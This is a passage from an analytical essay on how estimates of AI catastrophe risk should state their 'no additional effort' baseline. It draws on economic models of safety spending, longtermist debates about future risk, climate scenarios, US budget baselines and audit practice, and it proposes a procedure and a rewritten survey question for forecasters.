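| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
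| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

In the main case, the United States would spend more than $4 trillion a year for ten years to lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. This result depends much more on V being enormous than on the baseline risk being high. Quadrupling the baseline risk from 0.5% to 2% multiplies the best level of spending by only 2.8. Better technology can lower the best level of spending, since society spends less when spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk than when it would remove half.

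Because the assumptions are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including a risk of 0% to 2% if nothing is spent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When the range for the risk was extended to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and about an eighth of the simulations still gave zero. A high estimate of the risk therefore isn't enough to justify spending, even in a model that generally favors it.

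The 15.8% of GDP is total safety spending, measured from a baseline of zero, so it includes whatever people already spend. This matters little at present, because current spending is tiny compared with trillions of dollars. But the average benefit of the whole program differs from the benefit of adding to it. By Jones's formula, the first dollar in the main case yields roughly four dollars of benefit, while at 15.8% of GDP the next dollar only just pays for itself.

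The other feature is the source of the 1%. Jones supports his concern partly with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who gave medians of 5% and 10% without being asked to assume zero effort. If respondents were forecasting what will actually happen, including any mitigation they expected, the risk with no mitigation would be higher than those medians. Jones says he chose a conservative figure, and correcting for this would strengthen his case. The bigger weakness is that nobody has measured how effective the spending is.

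*The Economics of p(doom)* arrives at a similarly large number by a different comparison. With the risk set at 1%, the bottom of the range among AI experts, a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate the risk from AI. This is the value of removing all of the risk by any means, so it corresponds to V × R(b), the upper limit on what any safety program could be worth. It can't show whether a particular program is worth its cost. The paper's conclusion that current underinvestment is "colossal" also depends on an assumption, which Jones makes explicit, about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

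### High risk now and high risk later

So far we have treated V as a fixed number. For longtermists, V depends on how long humanity will last if it avoids this catastrophe, and that depends on later risks.

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is high should, for that reason, value reducing it less. Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper sets out the simplest version of the argument, which builds on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of the future, including this century, is v/r. That is 5v if the risk is 20% per century and 50v if it is 2%.

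Halving this century's risk alone therefore gains half a century's worth of value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% (a gain of 10% of 5v) or from 2% to 1% (a gain of 1% of 50v). In the first case, the larger fall in risk exactly makes up for the shorter future. Removing this century's risk gains only one century's worth of value, whatever the risk was.

When V is inversely proportional to the baseline risk r, the value of safety work on the constant-fraction curve no longer depends on r, whereas in the earlier result it rose with r. On the S-shaped curve, the value of a small effort becomes proportional to 1 − r, so it is always worth less at higher risk.

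When Thorstad changes the model so that risk falls permanently from 20% to 10% in every century, the value of the whole future rises from 4v to 9v. This gain is large but far smaller than the astronomical ones some longtermists describe. He also lets later centuries be worth more than earlier ones, but a high continuing risk makes it less likely that anyone will reach them. At a risk of about 19% per century, reducing it by a tenth is still worth at most four and a half times the value of the present century under the growth rates he considers.

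The astronomical values return under the "time of perils" hypothesis, the idea that humanity is passing through a short period of high risk and will be very safe afterwards. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000v. Lowering this century's risk to 10% then gains 100v, two hundred times as much as in the simple model. The gain depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If it lasts five centuries at 20% each, the same reduction this century gains only about 41v, because humanity must still survive the other four.

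Thorstad doubts that we live in such a time. One argument that we do is that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds no precise version that lowers the risk enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, so risk first rises with growth and then falls. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come more from new technology than from consumption, that spending may fail to contain them, and that real societies may not spend what they should. A third argument is that humanity will settle other planets, but this would do little against engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

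Thorstad sets aside the argument that many people in this debate find most convincing, that AI itself would end the dangerous period. A well-aligned and very capable AI could help prevent wars, pandemics and the building of other dangerous systems. He mentions this argument only in a footnote, as too difficult to settle in one paper. Some readers of Harris's summary thought he had left out the main reason for believing in a time of perils. Another reader defended the omission because a paper can't refute everything, and said it was wishful thinking to expect aligned AI to remove nearly all other risks forever.

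Wei Dai's reply doesn't depend on such a powerful AI. Dai argued that a civilization will eventually have discovered nearly all dangerous technologies, and can then build defenses without fear of surprises. The risk would stay at 10% per century only if some threat had no affordable defense. Dai put the chance of such a threat at perhaps 20%.

Thorstad's argument requires a good deal of confidence that risk will stay high, because even a small chance of a safe future greatly increases V. If someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century and gives a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.1% after this century, V is 0.99 × 5v + 0.01 × 1,000v, or about 15v. That is three times the 5v they would get if they were certain the risk would stay at 20%. With Dai's 80% chance of effective defenses in place of the 1%, V would be about 800v.

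*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point about the long-run rate. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought at least ten times too high. If the risk is constant, humanity's expected survival time is 1,000 years at 0.1% a year and 10,000 years at 0.01%. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

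None of this affects the case for safety work by a government that cares only about its living citizens. Jones gives no weight to future generations in arriving at 15.8% of GDP, and a 20% risk per century would barely shorten the few decades that the average person has left. Thorstad grants that reducing existential risk may be important, but he disputes the claim that it is overwhelmingly more important than anything else.

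For longtermists, the choice of baseline affects V as well as R, because the risk in later centuries depends on what people do about safety then. If safety effort stays frozen forever, the risk may be high in this century and every later one, which would make V small. If people respond to dangers as they appear, V can be huge, but today's risk is probably lower too. An argument that multiplies the high risk from the first case by the large V from the second combines two different baselines. Explaining why people would fail to respond this century but succeed afterwards can make the argument consistent. For instance, the first very powerful AI systems might arrive before anyone has learned how to control them.

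## How can an estimate state its baseline clearly?

Climate scientists, budget officials and auditors also estimate what would happen if nobody did anything new, and people in each field have argued over what "nothing new" means. Some of their remedies would work for AI estimates.

### Climate: what counted as business as usual

Researchers developed RCP8.5, the highest of the four standard greenhouse gas pathways, for a 2014 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It was supposed to show policymakers a "business as usual" world with little or no effort to cut emissions, according to Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*. It assumed that coal burning would increase by 500% by 2100, and warming under the pathway would reach about 5°C.

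Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, urged people to stop treating the worst-case scenario for climate warming as the most likely outcome. They argued that business as usual had changed even within the previous decade. In effect, people were quoting something close to a zero-effort baseline as a forecast.

The commentary drew some criticism. In *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, the climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) pointed out that Hausfather had recently argued, along similar lines, that business as usual would probably bring only about 3°C of warming instead of the usual 3–5°C. A *Wall Street Journal* op-ed had then relied on that argument while dismissing the need for rapid cuts in emissions. The high pathway also has a scientific defense. Warming soils and permafrost could release carbon, so greenhouse gases could reach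 high concentrations even if people burned less coal than the pathway assumes. Engineers designing a sea wall also need to know about bad cases, including unlikely ones.

RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but called the change "just not very substantive". Renaming a scenario doesn't alter any calculation, but it matters to a reader who had mistaken 5°C for a prediction.

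Climate researchers now publish separate figures for separate conditions. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives four.

| What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Carry on with current policies | 2.7°C |
| Meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their binding long-term targets | 2.1°C |
| Keep every promise they have announced | 1.9°C |

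Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme puts warming at 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. A reader can see that the 2.7°C and 2.8°C figures are for much the same scenario and that the 1.9°C figure is for a different one. The name of an AI estimate could also include its condition, for example "risk under current laws".

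A baseline needs a date as well as a clear name. UNEP measures how far countries' pledges for 2035 fall short of a path that would limit warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Its 2025 report used a path on which deep cuts began in 2020. That path is now out of reach, so the 2026 report uses one that starts in 2025 and lets warming exceed 1.5°C for a while. For the same pledges, the shortfall is 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases on the new path and would have been 25 billion on the old one, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

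### Budgets: current law or current policy

When the US Congress considers a tax bill, it compares the bill with a projection of the budget without it. Brookings' *What are budget baselines* explains the two main ways to make that projection. A current-law baseline assumes that temporary tax cuts expire on schedule, while a current-policy baseline assumes that Congress extends them.

The difference mattered in 2025 because many of the tax cuts Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of the year. Extending them would cost about $4 trillion over ten years against the first baseline and nothing against the second.

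The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency, scored the bill that extended the tax cuts against both current law and current policy. CBO (2025) scored the Senate version against current policy, and Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reported the current-law figure. A letter from CBO's director, *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), gave both figures for the part of the bill that contained the tax cuts. Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* reported both for the final law.

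| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | Against current law | Against current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Senate version | Adds nearly $3.3 trillion | Cuts $507.6 billion |
| Finance title of the Senate version | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion | Cuts $0.3 trillion |
| Final law | Adds $3.4 trillion | Cuts $366 billion |

The two columns differ by about $3.8 trillion in every row. That is roughly the cost of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 tax act, a cost the current-policy baseline already includes. Readers who know this figure can convert an estimate from one baseline to the other. They can't do this with most AI estimates, which come with only one number.

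The choice of baseline also had legal consequences. Republicans were using a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if it doesn't increase deficits after the ten-year period. In its letter, CBO said the finance title would increase later deficits measured against current law, but not against current policy. The chair of the Senate Budget Committee, who supported the bill, had the power to choose the baseline. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who opposed it, compared his choice to a tenant's claim that another year's lease is free because it's only an extension.

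Someone arguing for or against an AI law could also choose the baseline that suits their case. Reporting the law's effect against two baselines makes that choice easier to notice.

CBO is fairly careful to label and date its baselines. It describes its usual baseline as a neutral benchmark that is "not intended to provide a forecast of future outcomes", in a passage quoted by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *The Better Budget Process Initiative*. CBO (2026) measured the 2025 law against its January 2025 baseline, updated for court rulings and government actions through April 10, 2025, and warned that later changes to tariffs and immigration policy would make actual results differ.

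Even so, the official baseline does not strictly follow current law. In *Basing budget baselines*, the law professor David Kamin points out that it lets temporary tax cuts expire but assumes that Congress will renew several large spending programs that also expire. Longer projections have been even less consistent. In 2012, CBO emphasized one in which federal debt passed 250% of GDP by the 2040s. A year later, its projection for 2040 was around 100%, largely because it had changed its assumptions about future laws.

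Kamin complains that such projections come with many technical assumptions but rarely with an explanation of what those assumptions represent. A model of AI risk that lists every growth rate and spending share can have the same fault. A sentence such as "this is the risk if governments pay no more attention to AI than they do now" would help readers more than a longer list of settings.

That sentence resembles Kamin's low-attention baseline, which is what one would expect if policymakers paid little attention to an issue. It may be the closest of his categories to what people mean by "no additional safety effort". It leaves routine work in place and is easy to imagine for a few years. It is harder to believe over several decades, because rapidly rising debt would attract attention, as would increasingly dangerous AI.

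### Auditing: which controls are gone?

Auditors and risk managers distinguish inherent risk from residual risk. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk* compares an organization's controls to a filter. Inherent risk is the water above it, and residual risk is the smaller amount that gets through. *Do auditors assess inherent risk as if there are no controls?* (Miller, Ramsay and Cipriano, 2012) explains that auditing standards explicitly require auditors to assess inherent risk without considering a company's internal controls.

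Inherent risk is therefore a zero-effort baseline, which people find very hard to imagine. *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk*, a post from the FAIR Institute, which promotes a method for putting numbers on risk, reports that when people who use the concept are asked to describe a workplace with no controls, they always leave some in, such as hiring checks or basic technology. If they removed every control, a bank's cafeteria would have no refrigeration, hygiene rules or checks on who became the chef, and it could be as dangerous as the department that handles the bank's cash.

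One response is to accept the extreme case. In *A Solution for Measuring Inherent Risk*, Jack Jones, who created the FAIR method, considers a ransomware attack on a company with no defenses, no backups and no paper records. The attack is practically certain to happen within a year, and the company can't recover, so the inherent risk is the entire value of the business. That answer is consistent, but Jones notes that many other scenarios would give the same one, so it can't be used to rank them. Gan's model of AI development has a similar problem. With all safety learning removed, the model's risk estimate is over 99%, and it would stay close to that under a wide range of views about how dangerous AI is.

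The FAIR Institute's remedy is to start from the current risk, identify the most important controls, and recalculate without them, one at a time or in groups. Someone estimating the risk of AI catastrophe can do the same by starting with a forecast and removing named safeguards. Removing some of them together would reveal safeguards that can substitute for one another.

### A procedure for AI estimates

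The following steps should be enough for most estimates.

1. Give the dates. "Safety effort as of December 31, 2026" is clear in a way that "current effort" isn't. The estimator should also say when the condition ends and whether it includes measures that people have agreed but not yet carried out.
2. Name the actors whose effort changes, such as governments or the five largest AI companies, and say what everyone else does. Usually the others should respond as the estimator expects them to.
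3. List the components held fixed. For a company these might be its safety staff, its computing budget for safety research and its published commitments.
4. For each component, say whether its amount, its share of a larger total, its growth rate or its rule for reacting to events stays the same.
5. Say whether the condition is observed or imposed, that is, whether people turn out not to act or something prevents them from acting.
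6. Report the forecast beside at least one figure for less effort and one for more, and name the main responses that the forecast counts on.

An end date in the first step keeps the condition believable. Kamin observes that baselines that hold the status quo fixed tend to become less coherent over longer periods. A world where governments add no AI rules for eight years is much easier to describe than one where they add none for the rest of the century.

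Dates also help when an estimator revises a number. UNEP's projection for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* attributes 0.1°C of that drop to changes in method. An AI researcher whose estimate falls from 20% to 15% can similarly separate the causes by re-estimating the risk under her old baseline. If she now puts that risk at 16%, four of the five points come from her new beliefs about AI and one from the change of baseline.

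CBO's estimates of the 2025 law illustrate the fourth step. The first left out how changes in the economy would affect the budget. Another, published in 2026, included those effects and accounted for reactions such as the Federal Reserve's response to stronger demand. CBO says which reactions each estimate includes.

The last step is to state how much a forecast depends on policies that nobody has specified yet. Kamin raises this issue for budgets. He expects that Congress will eventually control the national debt, so his preferred projection, which follows expectations, shows the debt under control even though nobody has decided which taxes will rise or which programs will shrink. He therefore also wants a measure of how much of the solution lawmakers have yet to specify. Similarly, a 12% forecast of AI catastrophe might assume laws that no legislature has drafted, and readers should know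 how much those laws lower the estimate.

### One question, rewritten

A typical vague question is "How likely is an AI catastrophe without additional safety effort?" Whoever asks it first has to choose a baseline. Suppose a legislator wants to know how much depends on new laws. The full question could read:

> An AI catastrophe here means that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future before January 1, 2101. (A) What is the probability of an AI catastrophe, allowing for everything you expect people to do about the danger? Which responses matter most to your answer? (B) Suppose no government adopts new binding rules on the safety of advanced AI between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2034. Rules adopted before 2027 take effect on schedule and stay in force, and officials use their existing powers as you would expect. What is the probability of an AI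 catastrophe? (C) Suppose instead that from January 1, 2028 to December 31, 2034, every country where companies train the most capable AI models requires a license for each training run and grants it only if independent testers approve the company's safeguards. Governments may also adopt other rules. What is the probability of an AI catastrophe? For B and C, assume that governments act this way however dangerous AI turns out to be, so their action or inaction is not evidence about the danger. Companies, researchers, funders and the public respond to events as you would expect, and so do governments from 2035 on.

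The forecast goes in part A, the risk with less effort in part B and the risk with more effort in part C. Part B holds the text of the rules fixed but not their enforcement, so the EU's AI Office could still start fining companies. The words "on schedule" are there to include New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on the first day of the freeze. The final paragraph treats the lower effort in part B and the higher effort in part C as imposed rather than observed.

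A foundation would need a different part B, perhaps one in which it makes no new grants after 2026 and other funders react as expected. The rest of the question could stay the same.

The invented researcher from earlier might answer 12%, 17% and 8%. She could publish these in one sentence: "I put the risk at 12%, rising to 17% if governments adopt no new binding rules before 2035 and falling to 8% if they license training from 2028." She expects rules that don't exist yet to lower the risk by five points, from 17% to 12%, and thinks licensing would lower it by another four, to 8%.

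Her answers also allow a rough check. If no new rules and full licensing were the only two possibilities, and p were the chance of no new rules, her forecast would have to satisfy

p × 17% + (1 − p) × 8% = 12%,

which makes p about 44%. If she said in conversation that the chance of no new rules was only 10%, her forecast should be about 9%, so she would need to revise something. In practice governments could also adopt weaker rules, and their choices would partly reflect how dangerous AI looked, so a mismatch is a reason to ask her more questions and doesn't prove that she made a mistake.

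### The costs of being specific

The rewritten question is about 200 words long, up from ten. Many people who would have answered the original would abandon the longer version, and those who finished might be unusually interested in the subject. Survey organizers could shorten it by asking everyone part A and then either part B or part C, chosen at random. Each respondent would still give two comparable figures.

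Extra detail can also distort the answers. Maguire, Moore and colleagues (2018) ran a survey for the US Environmental Protection Agency on how much people valued environmental improvements, described in *Muddying the Water*. They told one group that conditions would stay constant without new policies, another that conditions would decline, and a third that they would improve. The answers partly fitted standard economic theory, but people also reacted emotionally to the changing baselines, which made the results harder to interpret.

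Respondents may also reject a condition that seems unrealistic. Someone who can't believe that every government would do nothing new for eight years might ignore part B's condition and repeat their answer to part A. The organizers would wrongly conclude that this person thinks new laws are useless. They could catch some of these cases by asking anyone who gives identical answers to explain why in one sentence.

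Giving three figures and a page of conditions also creates false precision, because the figures look like measurements when all three are one person's judgment. If the researcher's forecast could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, as Ord says of his own estimates, her 12% means anything from 4% to 36%, a range that includes her other two answers.

The comparison between the answers may still be more reliable than any one of them. Climate Action Tracker's 2.7°C estimate has a range of 2.2°C to 3.4°C, far wider than the 0.1°C gap between current policies and the 2030 and 2035 targets. But if the planet is more sensitive to greenhouse gases than expected, both figures will be too low. Likewise, if the researcher's answers are all twice as high as they should be, the correct ones are 6%, 8.5% and 4%, and the risk without new rules is still about 1.4 times her corrected forecast.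 If she is wrong about how well laws work, however, the comparison will be wrong too. She can avoid some false precision by rounding her answers to 1 in 8, 1 in 6 and 1 in 12.

### Conditions that nobody can score

Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, the scores show whose probabilities are most accurate.

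An estimate of catastrophe is hard to score even without a condition, because there may be nobody left to score it if the catastrophe happens. If humanity is still around and in control in 2101, a forecaster who said 1% will get a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who said 20% will get 0.04. Lower scores are better, so the lower estimate will look more accurate even if the world avoided catastrophe only by luck.

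Conditions make this worse, because Part B becomes impossible to score as soon as any government adopts a new binding rule, which could easily happen in early 2027. Even if no government ever did, the score would be for the observed condition, not the imposed one. In the earlier two-world example, the risk was 35% if something prevented a response but 16% if people were seen not to respond. In the worlds where nobody responded, a forecaster who correctly answered 35% for the imposed condition would average a score of about 0.17, while one who answered 16% would average about 0.13 and look like the better forecaster.

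The condition itself is easier to check. A reader in 2030 can see whether governments have adopted new rules and, if so, stop treating part B as a description of where the world is heading. UNEP did something similar when it replaced the path that began in 2020. The reader couldn't make this check with "no additional safety effort", because it is unclear what would break that condition.

Researchers can also test on a smaller scale whether forecasters judge the effects of safety measures well. Suppose a regulator can afford extra testing for only 20 of 40 new AI models and draws lots to choose them. Beforehand, a forecaster predicts that 10% of the tested models and 30% of the others will have a serious incident within a year. Because the choice is random, it isn't evidence about which models are dangerous, so both predictions can be scored fairly. If 3 of the tested models and 5 of the others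 have incidents, the difference is 10 percentage points instead of the 20 she predicted, although with so few models the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

A good record over many such trials would be a reason to trust her view of how well testing prevents ordinary incidents. It would be much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because a catastrophe might come from a system that behaves well in every test.
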